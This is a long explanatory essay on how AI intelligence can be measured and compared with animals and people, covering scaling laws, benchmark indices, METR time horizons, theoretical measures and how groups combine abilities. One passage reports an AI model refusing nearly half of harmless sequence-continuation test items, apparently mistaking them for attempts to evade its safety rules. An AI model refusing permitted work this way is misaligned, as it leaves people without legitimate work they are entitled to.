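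Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of training models of many sizes. They hold over a very wide range, but they predict loss. During training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next word or word fragment, and loss measures how little probability it gave to the one that came next. Loss falls as a power of compute, not as a logarithm of it.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes this power easier to grasp by defining accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Accuracy then rises as the 1/20th power of compute, so doubling accuracy takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The table applies this rule to a model that starts with a loss of 1.

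| Compute | Loss | Accuracy (1 ÷ loss) | Logarithm of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.3 |

Each row uses a hundred times the compute of the row above. The improvements in loss get smaller, the improvements in accuracy get larger, and the logarithm of accuracy rises in equal steps, although all three columns describe the same models. Altman's rule follows from the scaling law only if we measure intelligence by the logarithm of accuracy, a choice the scaling law does not justify.

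Better prediction tends to go with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, so loss is relevant to ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares loss with human reaction time, which has a true zero and correlates weakly with intelligence. Someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as smart, and prediction error may be just as poor a guide to the size of a difference in ability. Altman's rule reasonably summarizes the experience that steady improvement has required rapidly growing budgets, but the scaling laws don't prove it.

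### One trend, two graphs

Two well-known measures try to track ability more directly. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. As Epoch AI explains, each benchmark has its own S-curve, which may be steep or shallow. The formula is

expected score = *S*(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is now the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is the steepness of its curve and *S* is the S-shaped function that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. With *a* set to 1, a model whose capability is two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and one that is a unit below scores 27%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same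 test.

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version of the scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The order depends on the subject. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which now lead the index.

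METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses time instead. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits an S-curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

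METR warned earlier in 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year.

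Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose from 150 to 166. This is an increase of about 11%, but the percentage is meaningless because the zero of the ECI is arbitrary. The time horizon grew more than 17-fold, if a working week is 40 hours. That ratio is meaningful because time has a true zero, but it describes only the length of tasks. The trend is close to a straight line on a graph of the ECI and an exponential curve on a graph of time horizons.

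Lewis argues that the two graphs differ only in their vertical axis. If we plot the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completes, the exponential curve becomes nearly straight. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Lewis suggests this happens because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Someone who knows the multiplication table can multiply two small numbers in a second, but might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics could solve in an hour.

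Treating time horizons as direct measures of ability implies that more than half of all progress in AI up to Claude Opus 4.6 happened between that model and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the gain of 426 minutes was larger than the whole gain from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people who used both models would say the difference between them was that large.

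Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids that conclusion, but the resulting steps may still be unequal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold steps.

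The ECI has a similar problem, because its equal steps depend on the choice of S-curve. Lewis points out that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well and would space the models differently. This matters most for claims about acceleration. Both measures began rising faster around 2024. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before then and tenfold a year afterwards. Lewis offers an explanation that doesn't require faster AI progress. Newer benchmarks, and METR's longer tasks, may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, so the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score. If the acceleration was real, the relationship between effective compute and task length has probably changed, unless effective compute also began growing faster.

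The rate at which models take on longer tasks of this kind is still fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and for their failed attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether the trend counts as linear or exponential growth in intelligence depends on the choice of unit, which the data don't determine.

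### What a higher score is worth

In *Three Observations*, Altman argues that the economic and social value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponential[ly]". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, even though a logarithmic scale might seem to imply that extra resources bring less and less benefit.

Both claims can be true. Suppose each step costs ten times as much as the one before. If each step multiplies the model's value by twenty, after three steps costs have risen 1,000-fold and value 8,000-fold, and it pays to continue. If each step multiplies the value by only five, value has risen 125-fold and the investment is much less attractive. The logarithmic scale describes the cost of a step but not its value, and Altman offered no measurement of the value.

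The S-curve shows why the value of a tenfold increase in compute can vary so much. On a benchmark where that increase multiplies the odds of success by 81, a model with a 1% chance at a task would rise to 45%, which could turn a useless tool into a useful one. A model that already succeeded 95% of the time would rise to 99.9%, which could be decisive for a surgical robot but hardly noticeable for a program that suggests films. A model that started with one chance in a million would still almost always fail. The benefit therefore depends on how many valuable tasks are within reach of the increase, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

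Competition can also turn small differences in ability into large differences in results. Lewis gives the example of football, where the greatest players can earn many times as much as ordinary professionals and win far more championships without running ten times as fast. A slightly better AI model might likewise take most of the customers.

A model can also gain many points without a matching gain in usefulness at work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success. METR also compares AI with people who are new to a project, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for a day. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows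 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap. Naam used models' ECI scores to estimate their METR horizons at 80% reliability, then compared these with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own internal work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from another index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

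A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the estimated level in about a year and a half. However, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. This finding covers only four months at one company, but if the difference persists, the gap between test scores and practical usefulness will keep widening.

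## Can one test measure animals, people and machines alike?

A dog cannot take any of the tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's time horizons depend on how long human professionals need for a job. To put dogs, people and machines on one scale, researchers need a test that all of them could in principle take and a unit that means the same thing for each. They have tried to base this unit on the reward an agent collects, a task's demands, how few people succeed at it, and how much searching it takes to find the answer.

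### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general of these measures in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment sends it an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Because the agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible, a tester can set it a task without using language, as a trainer teaches a dog tricks with treats.

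In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The measure adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer program could produce:

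Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means adding over all environments. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments where this total can't exceed 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program.

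The unit is therefore weighted reward. It has a true zero, so "twice as intelligent" would mean collecting twice as much of it. But the total also has a maximum, so no agent, however superhuman, can score more than twice as high as one that already collects half the maximum.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding *K*(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for determining whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A computer can get closer and closer to the true value, but we can't tell when it has reached it, so any practical test has to use an estimate.

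The score also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to write the environments. A chess environment needs only a very short program in a language with a built-in command for chess, but might need thousands of bits in another. Switching languages can change *K* by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But even a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight a millionfold. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that an agent with the highest possible score under one reference machine can score close to the minimum under another. Choosing the language is therefore much like choosing how much scent-tracking and algebra count toward the score.

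Giving simple environments more weight is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects this justification for the weights. The weights matter a great deal for animals. A forest full of smells, prey and other dogs would take a very long program to describe, so a dog's success there would add almost nothing to its score.

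### Eighteen kinds of demand

A more practical approach is to rate what ordinary questions require. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this for a collection of questions called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They wrote instructions for rating 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five are branches of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A question with ten easy additions involves more work than a question with one, but requires no more mathematical skill.

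OpenAI's GPT-4o followed these instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, giving each a level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of questions. Fifteen language models then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

The result is a profile instead of a single score. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it falls short on the second ability, and its higher level on the third can't make up for that. Zhou and colleagues found that models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding other minds.

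Zhou and colleagues wanted the levels to form ratio scales, so that a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. They suggest that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success. If a model has a 99% chance of answering a level 2 question correctly, its log-odds are about 2 (in base 10). At level 4 they would be 1, a 91% chance, and at level 8 they would be 0.5, a 76% chance.

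This rule can't hold for questions that a model usually gets wrong. A 1% chance of success is a log-odds of about −2. Halving that gives −1, or a 9% chance, so doubling the demand would make the question easier. The S-curves that Zhou and colleagues fit to their results don't have this problem, because each extra level of demand subtracts the same amount from the log-odds. But doubling the demand on such a curve doesn't generally halve the log-odds, so the rule doesn't give "twice the demand" a clear meaning.

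In practice, they set the levels by a rule of thumb that with each step up, about a tenth as many people can answer a question correctly. They based this on how many people complete each stage of education, then applied it to every scale. If the rule is correct, the levels are logarithmic, and people who can answer correctly become about a hundred times rarer from level 2 to level 4, and again from level 4 to level 6.

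### One person in how many?

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to check the rule of thumb against people's test results. On their scale, a question is at level *L* if about one person in *B*^*L* can answer it, where *B* is the base. As a formula, *L* = −log_*B*(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly.

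With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, and one that half of all people can answer is at level 0.3. A question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it, level 2 if one in a hundred can, and level 5 if one in 100,000 can. The world has about 8 billion people, so a question that only one of them could answer would be at about level 9.9. If nobody can answer a question, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level, so the scale can't measure how far a machine has gone beyond the best human. It also can't separate abilities at the bottom, because everything that all people can do is at level 0, including most of what a dog can do.

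Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues took written questions from school surveys and reasoning tests and asked language models to estimate how the world's population would do on them. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in the international PISA survey could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his stride. A language model had to turn this into an estimate for people of all ages and countries, allowing for schooling, forgetting and illness.

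To test the method, they gave the models one subgroup's results and asked them to estimate the full sample's. On a set of reasoning tests taken mostly online, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international survey of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their TIMSS estimates correlated with the true figures at 0.71 at most, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at 0.83 on average. For a group of countries that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, the models' correlation was close to zero. The estimates for the whole world could be even less accurate, and there are no true figures to check them against.

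With that caution, the results suggest that a single base of 10 is wrong. A step up in the ADeLe levels makes success much rarer for some kinds of demand than for others:

| Demand | Estimated base | How many times rarer success becomes over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | 32 | about 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 300 |
| Metacognition (judging one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
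| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 10 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Once they had put the scales into common units, Romero and colleagues found that current AI stands higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in its other abilities. They don't rank individual models. The correction matters because equal ADeLe scores in two abilities can represent very different standings relative to people. Going by the table, if a model rises four levels in knowledge, the people who can match it become about 670 times rarer, but if it rises four levels in quantitative reasoning, they become only about nine times rarer. Some of the scales may have low bases because they lack hard questions, however, and Romero and colleagues suggest adding more difficult ones at the top of the comprehension and spatial scales.

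The reference population also includes babies and people with dementia, so reaching the "human level" on this scale is easier for a machine than matching a typical healthy adult.

### Difficulty in bits

A scale based on human success rates can't measure the difficulty of a question that no human can answer. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to calculate difficulty from the question itself. In the test, called C-test ONE, test-takers give the next terms of a sequence. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, which are the first letters of the symbols of the chemical elements, in order.

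Anyone who knows the rule can continue the sequence easily, so the difficulty lies in finding it. Hernández-Orallo measures this with the help of a small language model, Qwen3-14B, which serves as the reference machine. It receives the sequence along with a hint, such as "chemical elements", and tries to continue it. The difficulty is the cost of the cheapest hint that works plus the logarithm of the running time:

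difficulty in bits = cost of hint + log₂(running time)

The number of bits the hint adds depends on how likely the reference model was to come up with it by itself after reading the sequence. If the chance was 1 in 1,024, the hint adds 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. The running time is the number of words or word fragments the model processes. If that number is also 1,024, it adds another 10 bits, for a total of 20.

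A program that tried possible hints, starting with the most likely, would need at most about 2^20, or a million, steps to solve this 20-bit item. Each extra bit doubles the number of steps, so a 40-bit item could take about a trillion. The scale is therefore logarithmic by design, since it measures the logarithm of search effort.

Including the running time also makes this measure computable, unlike Legg and Hutter's, because a search can abandon programs that run too long. In practice, Hernández-Orallo tries only promising hints suggested by another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the published difficulty of an item is an upper estimate that a better hint could lower.

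Each sequence also needs a single right answer. The test excludes the sequence a, b, b, c, c because two about equally simple rules give different next letters. If the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is c. If the rule is to write one a and then two of each later letter, the next letter is d.

Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 items. Of these, 107 produced the same sequence reliably, 71 had no rival rule of similar simplicity, and Qwen3-14B managed to continue 51 with the help of some hint. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models:

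- from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 nano
- from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5
- from Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite
- two small open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B

Each model had three attempts at every item and had to get the next five terms right. Across the 51 items, difficulty in bits had a correlation of −0.79 with success, so the models failed more often on items with more bits. Counting the characters in the original description of the rule is a much cruder measure, but it does nearly as well, with a correlation of −0.68. For the ten of the twelve models that the Epoch Capabilities Index covers, scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the index.

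The fitted chance of success for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, drops below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380. Only ten of the 51 items lie in that range, which is not many for measuring better models. But the results do show that a weak model can set and check questions that defeat a much stronger one, because the weak model starts with the rule that the stronger one has to find.

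The Claude models' scores need to be interpreted with particular care. Fable 5.1 at first refused nearly half the requests, perhaps because the odd strings of letters looked like attempts to get around its safety rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which wrote about two fifths of the replies counted as Fable's.

Bits have a true zero, and Hernández-Orallo hopes that they form a ratio scale for ability as well as difficulty. If they do, changing the reference machine should only change the size of the unit, like switching from metres to feet. The results fit this well. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, the twelve models' abilities were about 1.46 times as large and stayed almost exactly in proportion.

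It's less clear what a difference in ability means. According to the fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time at about 160 bits and Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 87. Taken literally, the 73-bit gap means GPT-5.6 Sol can manage a search about 10^22 times as long. The two models' computing power doesn't differ by that much. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably makes better guesses about which rules to try, so it skips most of that search. Each extra bit therefore doubles the work for a searcher that relies on Qwen3-14B's guesses, which may be very different from doubling the resources behind the model taking the test. Hernández-Orallo suggests comparing the two in future work.

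### Giving machines the animals' tests

No animal has taken any of these four tests. Universal intelligence comes closest in principle, because an animal can respond to rewards, but nobody can calculate an exact score for any agent. The other three use written questions, so a dog would fail them all however intelligent it was.

The Animal-AI Environment takes the opposite approach and gives machines tasks based on experiments with animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a virtual laboratory. It is a three-dimensional computer game in which the player searches a walled arena for green spheres that stand for food and avoids objects that stand for electric shocks. Researchers can add ramps, tunnels, boxes and buttons. The main set of 900 tasks tests spatial reasoning, memory, a sense of number and the use of tools.

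More than 12,000 further tasks test object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. In one, the player cannot move while a green sphere drops behind a wall, and must then find it. Toddlers and apes faced the same kind of problem when an experimenter hid food under a cup.

The score depends on a reward that falls slightly with every moment and rises when the player reaches a sphere. The researchers set a pass mark for each task, so one can compare how many tasks a child and a machine pass.

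In 2022 some of the same researchers compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI systems from an earlier competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation. The children were much better at going around obstacles, working out where a reward must be, and remembering hidden objects. Both did badly at using tools. In 2024 a team that included some of these researchers tested general-purpose language models that can interpret images by having them control the player. The models could do some of the tasks without special training, but children still did better. That result is more than two years old, and AI has improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about current models.

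Even here, the comparison with animals is indirect, because the animals did their tasks in real rooms with real food. A dog in the virtual arena would have no scent to follow and would have to learn what a screen is. A machine that passes the hidden-sphere task has solved a problem like the one a dog solves, but under conditions that suit the machine. A direct comparison with primates is possible, since they have played similar games in other research. Animal-AI's controls are simple partly so that animals could use them.

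### Does it matter that no single number fits?

If different tests favor different creatures, perhaps even a better test could not rank them all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this view and call AI a "strange intelligence". Human intelligence is familiar to us, and a dog's is fairly familiar because dogs also have bodies, look for food and find their way around. AI has a different structure and history, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect it to keep combining superhuman abilities with failures that hardly any person would make.

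One of their examples is image recognition. Researchers can change a picture too slightly for people to notice, yet cause a program that had identified it correctly to give an absurd answer. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to later experiments which found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns that people cannot see. Optical illusions also cause people to make ridiculous mistakes, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

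They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it can do much else. Doing well on IQ test items may go together with wider abilities in people, but it need not in other animals or machines. AI may therefore never resemble a person overall, and could be far ahead of us at most things while still failing at something a child can do.

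*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in the newsletter *AGI Friday*, replies to the objection that intelligence is not a single scale. It cites a spoof paper that claimed to prove machines could never be larger than people, on the grounds that size could mean height, weight or volume and so "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. Yet some machines are plainly larger than people. Similarly, a child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee at some point, even though nobody can name the day. Chimpanzees may still be better at a few mental tasks, but they survive only because people allow it.

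The reply works well when one system is better at nearly everything. Suppose a model's levels on four abilities rise from 1, 2, 4 and 2 to 3, 4, 5 and 4. The new version ranks higher whatever weights we choose, but the weights determine how much it has improved. Its score triples if only the first ability counts and rises by a quarter if only the third does. So the overall level of AI can rise even if there is no fact about how many steps it has risen.

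A single number also works better for comparing language models with each other than with dogs. The models that did well on C-test ONE mostly did well on Epoch's index too, so ranking them by one number loses relatively little information. A dog and a language model have almost opposite strengths, so their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets.

The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which people can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than they are. By that definition, an AI could far surpass people on average and still never qualify because of one lasting weakness. A commenter on the essay expects such weaknesses to last, but thinks AI systems will learn to work around them, as people turn on the light in a dark room. Anyone worried about what AI can do to the world would then learn more from its strengths than from when its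 last weakness disappears. An employer who wants to replace a person entirely would care more about the weaknesses, because a single missing ability can be enough to spoil the job.

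## How much should combining components add?

A worker who lacks one ability can team up with somebody who has it, and people who often get a question wrong can take a vote. How much they gain depends on the rule for combining their contributions into one result. For example, a dog adds almost nothing to a person under some rules but makes a nearly impossible job easy under others.

### Adding up the neurons

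The crudest rule is to add the components' resources and find the total on a logarithmic scale. A dog's 0.53 billion cortical neurons add 3.5% to a person's 15 billion, or about 0.015 of an order of magnitude. At 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase, the rough rate the LessWrong writer proposed for training compute, the dog adds about three quarters of a point. Doubling the person's neurons would take 28 dogs and add 15 points.

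These figures are only an illustration. Nobody has shown that the rate applies to neurons, and minds don't combine in this way. The same arithmetic implausibly gives two people a combined IQ 15 points above their individual level, even if they have never met, and gives a company of 1,000 people an IQ 150 points above that of its typical employee.

Two separate brains exchange far less information than the neurons inside one brain do, and the second brain repeats a lot of what the first already does, such as seeing, walking and remembering the way home. Adding up neurons therefore overstates what a similar partner contributes. It also ignores what the neurons are good at. A person's 15 billion neurons, for example, are not much use for following a scent, so the total can badly understate what a partner with different abilities contributes.

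### Many attempts, one success

Under the best-of-n rule, the components work separately and keep the best result. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, independent of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here is what happens when each attempt has a 1% chance:

| Attempts | Chance of success | Log-odds |
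|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −2.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | −1.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 4.4 |

While success is still unlikely, making *n* attempts multiplies the odds by about *n*, so the return is logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in attempts adding about 1 to the log-odds. Once success is likely, the log-odds grow in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, for example, every further hundred attempts cuts the remaining chance of failure by nearly two thirds. A crowd's returns can therefore look logarithmic on a hard task and linear on an easier one.

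If *p* is one in a million, a hundred attempts raise the chance of success only to one in 10,000, and if *p* is zero, no number of attempts will help.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal. An agent that solves 1% of a set of problems might have a 1% chance at each one, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the others. A hundred attempts at each problem would raise its score to 63% in the first case but leave it at 1% in the second.

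Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. A hundred attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, produce on average one right answer and 99 wrong ones, and the checker accepts about one of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is right only about half the time. Some good ideas are hard to recognise in advance. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator first took for a mistake, and it helped win the game. A committee of strong human players would probably have rejected it.

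Many tasks have no clear line between success and failure, and the group wants the best idea it can get. Suppose each person offers one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 ideas will then average about 65, the best of 100 about 75, the best of 1,000 about 82 and the best of a million about 99. Each tenfold increase in the number of people adds less than the one before, so under this assumption quality grows even more slowly than a logarithm.

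Members can also take turns, each improving on the last one's solution. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared this method with best-of-n in simulations and experiments. Which method did better depended on the complexity of the problem and on how much of it each individual could change.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

A group that can't recognise the right answer can still vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that, on a question with two possible answers, a majority is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as the group grows.

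Three voters reach the right decision if all three are right or if exactly two are, which happens with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The same reasoning gives the results for larger groups:

| Voters | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% | Each right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
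| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | 74% | almost 100% |

In the right-hand column, each additional hundred voters eventually multiplies the odds of a correct decision by nearly eight. The log-odds therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of voters, which is much better than a logarithmic return. In the left-hand column, adding voters makes a correct decision less likely. If each voter is right exactly half the time, adding more voters makes no difference.

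With more than two possible answers, the threshold can be below 50%. If 30% of voters know the answer to a sum and the rest make scattered errors, the right answer is the most common one and will win in a large enough group. But if 40% make the same error, that wrong answer will win.

Adding less reliable voters can also lower a group's accuracy. If someone who is right 80% of the time joins two people who are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 74% of the time. Without the stronger voter, it would take 17 of the weaker ones to reach 80%. A better method weights each independent voter by their log-odds of being right. The strong voter then gets 0.60 and each weak one 0.18, so two weak voters can't overrule the strong one. Four can if they all agree, but adding four raises the group's accuracy only from 80% to 80.5%.

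Condorcet's second condition, that voters' errors be independent, is hard to meet even when a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that jurors hear the same witnesses, share a language and many assumptions, and may all be trying to concentrate in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

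For example, suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of trials and is misleading in the other 20%. Each juror has a 70% chance of being right in the first kind of trial and a 20% chance in the second. On average a juror is right 60% of the time, just like the voters in the right-hand column. But the majority verdict of 101 such jurors is right only 80% of the time, and a million jurors would do no better, because the majority is almost certain to be right when the evidence points the right way and wrong when it is misleading.

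In general, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the proportion of cases in which its members' shared circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the proportion in which they favour neither side. Adding members averages out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share. Using members who rely on different evidence and methods would help more than enlarging the group.

Groups usually combine numerical estimates by averaging them, and the effect of differences between members is then exact:

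squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the estimates

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. If two people guess that a 100-kilogram pig weighs 80 and 130 kilograms, their average guess is 105. Its squared error is 25, while their individual squared errors average 650. The difference is 625, which is the spread of their guesses. Since the spread can't be negative, the average guess never has a larger squared error than the members have on average, so weak synergy is almost guaranteed. Strong synergy isn't guaranteed, because the average can still be worse than the best member's guess. If the first person had guessed 99, the average would have been 114.5, which is further from the true weight.

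Shared errors also limit how much averaging helps. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a million estimates is no more precise than the average of ten independent ones.

### Jobs that need several abilities at once

Voting and repeated attempts work best when the members are already fairly good at the whole task. A partner who is hopeless at most of it can still be valuable if the task needs several abilities and the partner supplies a missing one. On such tasks, one shortfall brings the score close to zero, and the forum reader's argument about them applies to teams as well as to single AI systems.

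Imagine a rescue after an avalanche, with invented chances of success at each part:

| | Finding the victim by scent | Choosing where to search | Giving first aid | Whole rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1% | 90% | 90% | 0.8% |
| Dog | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| Person and dog | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

If the three parts of the rescue are independent, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of completing each part. The dog alone is about ninety times less likely to succeed than the person alone, but its help makes the person ninety times more likely to succeed, raising the person's log-odds from −2.1 to +0.4. Adding up neurons did not predict an effect this large, and neither repeated attempts nor voting could gain so much from such a weak partner.

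This is the strongest case for disproportionate gains from combining unequal components, but it has limits. A second dog would raise the chance of finding the victim to 99% if the two dogs' errors were independent, but the chance of a successful rescue would rise only from 73% to 80%. No number of dogs could raise it above 81%, because the person would still have to do the other two parts. The dog must also be able to tell the person what it has found. If the person understands the dog only half the time, the pair's chance of a successful rescue falls to 36%. And some member of the team must already have the missing ability.

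Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of wages and wealth on similar arithmetic. O-rings are the seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although it had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model a product requires *n* tasks, with one worker for each. A worker's skill *q* is the share of the product's value that is expected to survive their work. Leaving out machinery and other capital, the expected output is

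*n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

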